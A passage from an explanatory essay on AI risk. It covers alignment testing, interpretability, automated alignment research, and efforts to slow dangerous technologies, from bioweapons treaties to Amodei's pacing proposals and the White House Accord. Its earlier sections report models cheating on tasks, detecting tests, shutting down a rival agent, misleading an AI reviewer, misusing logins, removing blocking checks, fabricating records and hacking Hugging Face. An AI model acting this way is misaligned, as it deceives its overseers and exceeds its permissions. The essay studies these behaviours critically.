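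Enhancement may also come too late. A company can train and test a new AI model in months, while surgeons must follow patients with brain implants for years to learn whether the implants are safe. Even if people successfully merged with machines, their advantage might not last, as Vinge's own chess example suggests. Teams of people and computers beat computers playing alone for some years, but the programs eventually became so good that a human partner added little.

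Intelligence amplification in Vinge's broad sense is now routine, because millions of people work with AI assistants. But AI researchers use the same assistants to build more capable AI, so amplification hasn't turned out to be a separate or slower route to superhuman intelligence.

### Why Anthropic's models were low-risk in 2026

Many developers shape their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. The method rewards whatever looks good to the judges, which may include a convincing lie. Paul Christiano, one of its inventors and now a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, argues in lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Penalties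 for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks none of the proposed fixes can be relied on yet.

Hubinger's description of mostly well-behaved models and Christiano's warning are compatible. A model can be honest and helpful in millions of ordinary conversations and still cheat on a long task that it can't complete honestly. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged there to be a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act against people's intentions and contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its misalignment risk rating from very low to low, according to ITmedia's Japanese news report *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*. In one experiment, where several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and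 good evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 forcibly shut down a rival. Researchers had designed the tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the results don't show how often it happens in normal use.

In October, METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

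The review was fairly brief and used only the internal version of Anthropic's own report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions.

A low risk that depends on limited capability may not last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and a 2 percent chance that a model with such a goal could cause a catastrophe before anyone stopped it. The overall risk is 0.1 percent. If the next model is equally likely to have a dangerous goal but has a 40 percent chance of succeeding, the risk rises to 2 percent, even though alignment has not got worse. For this reason, METR's agreement with Anthropic is only limited reassurance about later models.

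Better tests would help, but models can often detect when someone is testing them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often tried to work out what the testers wanted respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests made these models look worse than they were, although one would expect models to behave better when they detect a test. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so such tests may be good enough to choose the safer of two models but not to estimate how often either one will misbehave.

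### Looking inside the network

Researchers in the field of *interpretability* try to read a model's goals directly instead of guessing them from its behaviour.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers first looked for single neurons that stood for single concepts, such as cats, and didn't find them. In 2023 they had more success with combinations of neurons. If neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", and neurons 1 and 3 mean "chair", a network can represent far more concepts than it has neurons, since a thousand neurons form 499,500 different pairs.

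In 2024 and 2025, methods that had worked on very simple networks were failing on real language models. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results. A combination that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. Researchers gave up hope that one technique would explain everything.

Some researchers now think the field gave up on studying single neurons too early. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, examined the open model Qwen3-32B and estimated that roughly 90 percent of its neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Zvi's *I Can See Everything* calls this an important result but warns against comparing it with an earlier figure of 1.7 percent, as people had done. Even a complete list of these jobs would leave much to explain, just as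 someone who knew what every employee of a company did might still not know what the company was planning.

Partial understanding can still be useful. Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, about his team's turn to safety problems it could test on today's models, cites Anthropic's study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. They learned, without a full map of the network, that its good test results depended partly on noticing the test. Yudkowsky's plan needed much more understanding, because a developer can't prove that a goal will survive a rewrite without knowing exactly what the goal is.

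### AI as safety researcher

If people can't do alignment research fast enough, AI might do some of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried this on ten known failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

For each failure, the researchers chose a small open model and three to five public tests. Five AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, read a survey of earlier research and proposed training methods. Each method had about 30 minutes on one chip, and then a separate program scored the trained model. The agents shared their results and tried again for up to 48 hours. They never saw the test questions and were not allowed to copy answers from a more capable model. Any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge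 or following instructions was disqualified.

The score measured how far a method closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. A method that raised a model from 60 to 80 percent on a test closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together before taking a root, so the agents had to improve results on every test to score at all. A method that closed 64 percent of the gap on one test and none on another would score zero, while an ordinary average would give it 32 percent.

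For all ten failures, the agents' best method also improved the model's result on a test they had not been told about. The methods the researchers selected for further trials worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. Each winning AI method was also the best of roughly 150, so it probably benefited from some luck. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

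In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 training examples that brought the early version to 65 percent on an audit of all ten failures. The released model, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent. This is the closest practical test so far of Yudkowsky's problem of passing good behaviour on to a more capable successor. The experiment was easier than Yudkowsky's problem because people had defined the good behaviour in advance and an outside audit could measure it.

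Chen and colleagues identified cheating by AI agents doing research in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Usually an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight attempts an agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved the methods. None of these 39 attempts became a reported method. However, the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so the monitoring might miss more determined cheating.

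### Failures that nobody has described

An AI researcher can improve a test score only if the test exists. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures have no test, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to create one. Those failures could still become dangerous in a more capable model.

Their results give some reason to hope that fixes spread beyond the tests used to find them. When agents worked on several tests of the same failure, the improvement carried over to an unfamiliar test, but when they worked on only one, it did not. This suggests that varied tests lead a model to change its behaviour more generally. But the unfamiliar test still measured the same failure. Researchers could check whether fixes reach undescribed failures by having the agents work on nine failures and then measuring a tenth that nobody had mentioned to them, but the main experiments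 did not do this. Correcting one failure can also make another worse, which is a reason for pessimism.

Companies can also search for new failures. OpenAI gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to change a model's tasks and surroundings until it misbehaves. The auditors have caught models using other people's login details, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. Once staff confirm such a failure, they can turn it into a regular test, and AI researchers like Chen's can work on it. Progress on measurable failures therefore helps with unknown ones, if somebody finds them early enough.

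Rare failures are the hardest to find in an audit. If a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks, an audit of 100,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. A company whose model performs ten million tasks a day would see that failure about ten times a day. A failure that appears only when a model is capable enough to overpower its overseers would not turn up in any audit of a weaker model.

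AI researchers might also share the same blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about this even if no AI system tries to sabotage the work. They argue that alignment research includes important tasks that have no clear measure of success and whose results people find hard to judge. AI researchers could make systematic mistakes on those tasks that neither people nor other AI systems notice, leaving everyone confident in an unsafe model. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98 percent of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique. If that technique had a hidden flaw, running more copies of the same AI researcher would probably not expose it.

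Slow testing could also hold alignment back. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some failures may appear only when a model works for days on a real project. Testing a fix for those failures would take many long trials, while developers could still measure gains in capability quickly. Alignment could then fall further behind capability even as it improved.

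## Can dangerous technologies be given up or slowed?

If alignment research can't keep up with AI's capabilities, people could hold the capabilities back instead. Joy proposed this in 2000 for the most dangerous GNR technologies. He called it *relinquishment*, which means deliberately not developing a technology or not pursuing a field of knowledge. He settled on it after ruling out defensive shields, which seemed to him at least as dangerous as the technologies they would guard against, and escape into space, where most people couldn't go and the same problems would probably follow.

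### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy thought the greatest risk might be an arms race, because a race is very hard to end. Physicists started work on the atomic bomb because they feared that Hitler would get one first. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of them suggested stopping, but Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work at Los Alamos, argued that the United Nations, soon to be founded, ought to know about atomic weapons from the start. Joy suspected that the work continued more because of momentum than because of this argument, since the first test was nearly ready. If he was right, the best time to give up a technology is well before it is finished.

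As evidence that countries can give up dangerous technologies, Joy pointed to biological weapons. In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would renounce them without waiting for others to do the same. Joy's explanation is that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy. A country with nuclear weapons gained little from a better germ weapon, and inventing one might have supplied the design to a hostile state or a terrorist group. International treaties against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed. Joy hoped that countries could build on them to eliminate nuclear weapons too, and so acquire "a habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies".

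Someone would have to check that everyone kept their promises. Joy argued that this gets harder in direct proportion to the difficulty of telling forbidden work from legitimate work. Atomic tests are hard to hide, and instruments easily detect radioactivity, but a laboratory that designs drugs may use the same machines as one that designs plagues. Suppose inspectors correctly identify nine of ten secret weapons laboratories but also wrongly accuse 1 percent of 10,000 honest ones. They will make about 100 false accusations, and only about one accusation in twelve will be right. If the two kinds of work were easier to tell apart, and inspectors wrongly accused only 0.01 percent of the honest laboratories, nine accusations in ten would be right.

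Joy therefore expected that the world would need inspections on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as buildings, and new legal protection for the trade secrets that inspectors would see. He accepted that people would strongly resist the loss of privacy. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if doing so seriously harmed them. He wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop his own work on software if he ever came to believe it was making the world more dangerous.

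### Why a ban might not hold

Von Neumann had rejected bans of this kind 45 years earlier. He argued in Fortune that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate "the lions from the lambs". Governments that tried to keep military science apart from open science succeeded for perhaps five years. That can be long enough for a useful military lead, but a ban has to last. It would also need worldwide enforcement, because anyone who broke it would gain an advantage over everyone who obeyed. He thought an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if nations had already settled their conflicts. He also doubted that people would accept such a ban unless the disasters they feared had already happened.

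Vinge argued that all advances in automation bring such large economic, military or even artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought progress towards the singularity would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it.

That conclusion holds only if somebody expects to benefit from developing the technology first. A government that expects to lose control of a superintelligence has no reason to build one before its rivals do. But governments may disagree about the danger, and one optimistic rival is enough to keep a race going.

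Kurzweil shared Joy's fears and thought it was right to give up some technology, but he disagreed with Joy about how much. He argued that nobody can cancel nanotechnology, because it comes from many separate projects that are all making things smaller. He thought a broad ban would push the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. It would also deny new treatments to millions of people with cancer, and any country or company that gave up technological progress would, in his view, commit economic suicide.

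Kurzweil's prediction about underground research is most convincing for technologies that a small group can develop in secret. A terrorist can hide a tank for growing bacteria, but nobody can hide a factory for advanced computer chips, which costs billions of dollars and depends on suppliers in several countries. Kurzweil's economic argument applies to both kinds of technology.

### Giving up less than a whole field

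Kurzweil's alternative was *fine-grained relinquishment*, which meant giving up only specific dangerous designs. His main example was a guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. It came from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation founded by Drexler. The institute also discouraged self-copying machines that could evolve. Kurzweil would have gone further and banned those that carry their own copying instructions.

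Rules like these hinder honest researchers very little. As Drexler later argued, a factory has no use for a replicator that can live in the wild. The proposed limits on mirror bacteria would also barely affect honest research. But such rules do little to restrain anyone who wants a weapon. Kurzweil knew this and also wanted regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance.

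In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom called for *differential technological development*, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He thought people probably couldn't prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but they could still try to have vaccines and sensors ready before new biological weapons arrived.

Suppose a new weapon will arrive in eight years and the defence against it in ten, and each year in between carries a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. The two-year gap then carries a risk of about 10 percent. If people can delay the weapon by one year and bring the defence forward by one year, the gap disappears. Von Neumann's estimate that successful secrecy lasts five years suggests a permanent ban would be hard to maintain, but five years is longer than the delay needed here.

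Differential development requires people to know which technologies are protective, and that can be hard to judge. AI that finds flaws in software helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them, so it matters who uses it first. Bostrom applied the idea in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he argued that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology. Superintelligence could help people survive nanotechnology, whereas people who got nanotechnology first would have to survive both. Someone who considers superintelligence by far the greater danger might instead prefer to delay it for as long as possible.

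Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed a related approach in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it *d/acc*, for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for decentralised, democratic or differential. He favours technologies that help people protect themselves without giving any central authority the power to decide who is dangerous. Examples include tools for cleaning indoor air, developing vaccines faster and making software more secure.

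These defences work well when they do not depend on outwitting an attacker. Good ventilation removes an engineered virus from a room just as it removes a natural one. It is much harder to name a defence that would protect people from a machine far more intelligent than they are. Buterin seems to have recognised this difficulty. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested a "soft pause" in case weaker measures, such as legal liability, were not enough. Governments would be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two to give people more time to prepare.

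### What happened when people tried

The ban on biological weapons is a less encouraging precedent than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

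Vinge could cite this as a case where a ban only ensured that somebody else went ahead. But the Soviet Union gained no obvious advantage from its programme, and there is little reason to think the United States would have been safer if it had continued its own. The episode shows that promises can fail, but because the convention had no inspectors, it leaves open whether inspections would have helped.

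The 1993 convention on chemical weapons does have inspectors. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. But inspectors can watch a country destroy a declared stockpile much more easily than they can find an undeclared one. Syria joined in 2013 and later used chemical weapons again.

Biologists had more success restraining their own research. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One fear was that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and cause cancer. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the pause with rules graded by risk. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories or bacteria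 too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous experiments had to wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as researchers learned that most of the work was safer than they had feared.

The scientists at Asilomar gave up very little. The pause lasted about seven months, many laboratories depended on government grants they could lose, and hardly anyone had a product to sell. Genentech, which did most to commercialise the technique, did not start until 1976. The danger also turned out to be small. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that researchers can agree on narrow, temporary limits, but not that they would obey a limit that cost them a lot of money.

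Governments did much worse with nuclear weapons. In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international agency would control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Baruch also insisted on punishments for violators that no great power could veto. Joy cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought this demand made failure inevitable, though Stalin would almost certainly have rejected the plan anyway. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

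The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviets to open their territory to inspection while only the Americans had the bomb, and the Soviet plan would have required the Americans to give up the bomb without knowing whether the Soviets were building one.

Countries later had more success at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Treaties and alliances are part of the reason. Another is that making plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes large facilities, which inspectors have a fair chance of finding.

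### Does frontier AI resemble the successes?

Restraint was easier when few people could do the dangerous work, inspectors could see what it required, and nobody lost much by stopping. The table compares the historical cases with *frontier AI*, the most capable models at any given time.

| Case | Who could do the work | How visible it was | What stopping would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons, 1969 | A few states | Easy to hide | Little military value and no profit |
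| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A limited number of laboratories | Fairly visible through grants and publications | A few months of research |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | One state, with another soon to follow | Large plants, but in closed countries | Decisive military power |
| Spread of nuclear weapons since 1970 | States with advanced nuclear industries | Large plants, many open to inspectors | A weapon, though not civilian nuclear power |
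| Frontier AI, 2026 | A few companies | Large data centres, but easily hidden ideas | Very large profits and perhaps military power |

The best reason to think that people could restrain frontier AI is that only a few companies supply the chips it needs. Leading models are trained on enormous numbers of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Large data centres also use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could therefore count chips, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium.

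Counting chips gets less useful as algorithms improve. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, so a treaty covers every data centre of that size. If better algorithms cut the number needed by two-thirds each year, about 1,200 chips will be enough after four years. Someone could also steal the file containing a finished model, and rivals can imitate a model by asking it questions. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had tried to copy Claude's capabilities in 151 million interactions, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

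The largest difference between AI and Joy's examples is profit. Anthrax was not profitable, but a government that stopped frontier AI would be stopping one of the world's most valuable industries. Joy anticipated this problem, and noted that nuclear technology, at least, had divided fairly clearly into civilian and military uses.

### Calls for a complete halt

The strictest recent proposal comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the right goals and that a first failure would kill everyone, so it does not matter which country builds one. They want an international treaty to monitor all large collections of advanced chips. To be cautious, they suggest making it illegal to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 unmonitored. They would also ban research into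 more efficient AI methods, and they want governments to be willing to destroy a data centre if a country refuses to comply.

A treaty that limited chips but let algorithms improve would slowly stop working, which is the reason for these extreme-sounding demands.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, Vinge's objection is much weaker. A country that got there first would destroy itself, so every government would have a selfish reason to join the treaty, even if it hated the other members. But governments would have to be very sure of the danger. One that put the risk of extinction at 5 percent might still accept that risk to stay ahead of a rival, and might regard a threat to bomb its data centres as a greater danger than AI. Enforcing the treaty against a country with nuclear weapons could itself start a catastrophic war.

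In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published a shorter and milder *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. The prohibition would leave companies free to build AI for medicine or other limited purposes, so it resembles Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment. Its weakness is that the boundary is hard to draw, because a model trained to write software can also help design more capable AI, and nobody knows how to tell in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence.

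A public campaign called Team Human has since asked for an international agreement to slow AI down, as Hiscott and Hendrycks report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026).

### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei asked companies to improve their models slowly enough for safety work to keep up, though he did not ask for a halt. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had started to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents might take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

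Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying them to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study these behaviors. He believed an extra year or two of alignment work before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

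His plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that somebody can check whether the companies keep their promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second needs government help, because competitors who agree to slow down together might break antitrust law. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested government waivers.

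Amodei would slow down only as far as the American lead over China allows, according to Qubit. His plan can therefore gain no more time than the length of that lead. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead and slow to half speed while their Chinese rivals continue at full speed. The rivals will catch up after 24 months, when the Americans will have made 12 months of progress and gained 12 extra months for safety work. If the Americans stop completely instead, the rivals will catch up after 12 months, so the gain is the same but comes over a shorter period.

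The outcome changes if the rivals also slow down, either by agreement or because they have been copying American models and now have less to copy. In the table, the Americans have the same 12-month lead and move at half speed.

| Rivals' speed | Time until they catch up | Extra time gained for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 24 months | 12 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 48 months | 24 months |
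| Half speed | Never | No fixed limit |

Amodei's "year or two" might therefore use up the whole lead unless China slows down too. He wants to protect the lead by continuing to deny China advanced chips and chip-making equipment. That would gain more time if no agreement is possible. It may also make an agreement less likely, since China would have to accept limits while the United States was trying to keep it behind, much as the Soviet Union would have under the Baruch Plan.

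### How companies and governments answered

Other AI leaders quickly supported Amodei. According to *‘We must slow the pace’* in Financial Express, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, wrote that Amodei was right.

The two governments that matter most were much less welcoming. President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Still, by November Amodei was praising the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

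In a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the education researcher Stephen Downes questioned whether Amodei's measures would address the danger Amodei described. He also quoted Anthropic's earlier view that a pause by one company would only change which company was in front. Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic's safety team, described the same dilemma among safety researchers, many of whom feel that if their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and that if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Vinge had used almost the same reasoning to argue that nobody could stop, but Benton quit and planned to evaluate AI companies from outside.

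Musk thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This would make it harder for criminals to misuse the models, but it would do little about recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Unreleased models can also do harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on a model that OpenAI had never released.

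In November 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls for legislation based on five principles. Companies would have to assess risks, allow testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and govern the pace of frontier AI more generally. He still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

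In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports several of these proposals but finds no explanation of why Amodei believes that Anthropic can build superintelligence safely, or would notice in time if it could not. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei would, his disagreement with supporters of a halt is mainly about what is politically possible, particularly with China; if not, they disagree about the danger itself.

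### The case against slowing down

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long objected to this way of talking about AI. At a technology conference in Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and argued that people make technology safe by developing it in the open, where others can examine it. On the podcast *No Priors* in early 2026, he added that constant talk about the end of the world scares people away from the investments that would make AI safer and more useful.

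Huang's argument has some support. Engineers learn from working systems, and Amodei conceded in his remark about bacteria that safety researchers needed more capable models than those of 2023. Wider access also lets outsiders find faults that a company has missed or would rather not publish. But researchers can keep studying today's models without training much stronger ones at full speed, and openness is risky if a model has a dangerous fault and can't be withdrawn. Huang also runs the company that sells most of the chips, so he has a lot to lose from a slowdown. That is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong.

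The most serious drawback of slowing down is that people would wait longer for the benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. In the extreme case where advanced AI could prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay would result in 60 million deaths, or 0.75 percent of the roughly 8 billion people alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a million deaths a year, a reduction of about 0.01 percentage points would be enough.

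Even very large medical benefits do not settle whether to delay AI. A year's delay makes sense to people who expect the added safety work to cut the risk by several percentage points, but not to those who think the risk is negligible. This calculation leaves out other harms of delay, such as prolonged poverty. It also assumes that slowing down makes AI safer. A badly designed pause could make AI more dangerous if chips piled up in the meantime and allowed a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended, or if only the more careful developers obeyed it.

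A strict halt would also give great power to the officials who inspect every data centre and decide who may train a model, and they could use it to harm political opponents or favour particular companies. Joy accepted a loss of privacy as necessary for survival, but Buterin prefers defensive technologies largely because he distrusts concentrated power.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, less than three weeks after Amodei's first essay, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, so Amodei and Huang signed the same document. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his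 ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The one-page Accord describes four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. One clause, probably prompted by the summer's incidents, commits the companies to ensuring that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

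At a meeting on 3 December, the companies and the government agreed on dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them.

| Deadline | What the companies should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal safety team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for internal controls; they also aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance |

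Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The signatories left open the possibility of turning its measures into law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. An auditor who depends on the company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Even well-meaning companies find real scrutiny uncomfortable. Zvi reports that AI companies have let evaluators in but not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

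Like the Asilomar rules, the Accord relies on the people who do the work to restrain themselves. But it does not ask any company to postpone anything, whereas the biologists agreed to postpone their most dangerous experiments. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

Embedding evaluators in AI companies could help a later slowdown. Amodei put this first in his plan because companies have no reason to trust one another's promises to slow down unless somebody can check them. Evaluators who know what normal training looks like inside each company would be better placed to notice if one of them secretly sped up, but there is currently no agreed speed to compare it with.

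## Will institutions and slow adoption contain the danger?

A society can hold a technology back without deciding to. Customers refuse to buy it, courts make it expensive, regulators demand tests, and companies take years to learn how to use it. Brown and Duguid (2001) made this argument in *Don't Count Society Out*, their reply to Joy. They agreed with him that self-replicating technologies were dangerous and that he was right to raise the alarm. But Joy had written that people were entering the new century with "no brakes", and they thought he had missed these social constraints because he looked only at the technology.

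### Tunnel vision

Brown and Duguid called this mistake *tunnel vision*. A forecaster works out what a technology could do in principle and leaves out everyone who might buy it, ban it or fight over it. In 1940, for example, the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would soon heat and light people's homes. He expected a reactor the size of a typewriter to power the family car, though he thought most families would prefer to travel by nuclear rocket. Langer admitted that nobody had worked any of this out yet, but thought the remaining problems were "difficulties of detail". In 1974, experts still expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century. It ended up with about 100 because of technical problems, costs, protests, regulation and the interests of coal and gas producers.

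Genetically modified crops met resistance much sooner. In the late 1990s, both supporters and critics thought their spread was inevitable. Then European campaigners fought them with laws and regulations, protesters in India attacked seed companies, and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Aventis CropScience had earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, but faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the maize contaminated other crops.

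Brown and Duguid argue that society and technology shape each other, so nobody can predict the future of either one alone. Their examples show this well for products that need willing customers, such as a crop that farmers stop planting when they can't sell it. But within five years of Langer's article, the United States had secretly built a uranium bomb, with no customer except its own government. The obstacles that stopped the nuclear car didn't prevent this, so Brown and Duguid's argument is much weaker for a technology that a state, a company or a criminal can use without anyone else's consent.

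### Malthus and the seaweed

Joy's greatest fear was self-replication, and Brown and Duguid pointed out that people had feared it before. By their account, the economist Thomas Malthus calculated around 1800 that by 2000 the population would be 256 times larger but food production only nine times larger. The world's population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept up. Farming became far more productive, and people who moved to industrial cities had smaller families.

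Malthus meant the 256-fold figure to show what would happen if nothing checked population growth, and he expected hunger and other checks to prevent it. But he underestimated how much food people would learn to grow and how many would choose to have fewer children. Like the 256-fold figure, the arithmetic behind gray goo depends on doubling continuing unchecked.

A replicator always depends on its surroundings, and people can change those. They have limited disease by washing their hands, passing sanitary codes and tracking infections. When Brown and Duguid wrote, an aquarium seaweed, *Caulerpa taxifolia*, was spreading off the coasts of France and California and displacing native seaweeds. They argue that people, unlike the native seaweeds, can organise against a replicator that threatens them.

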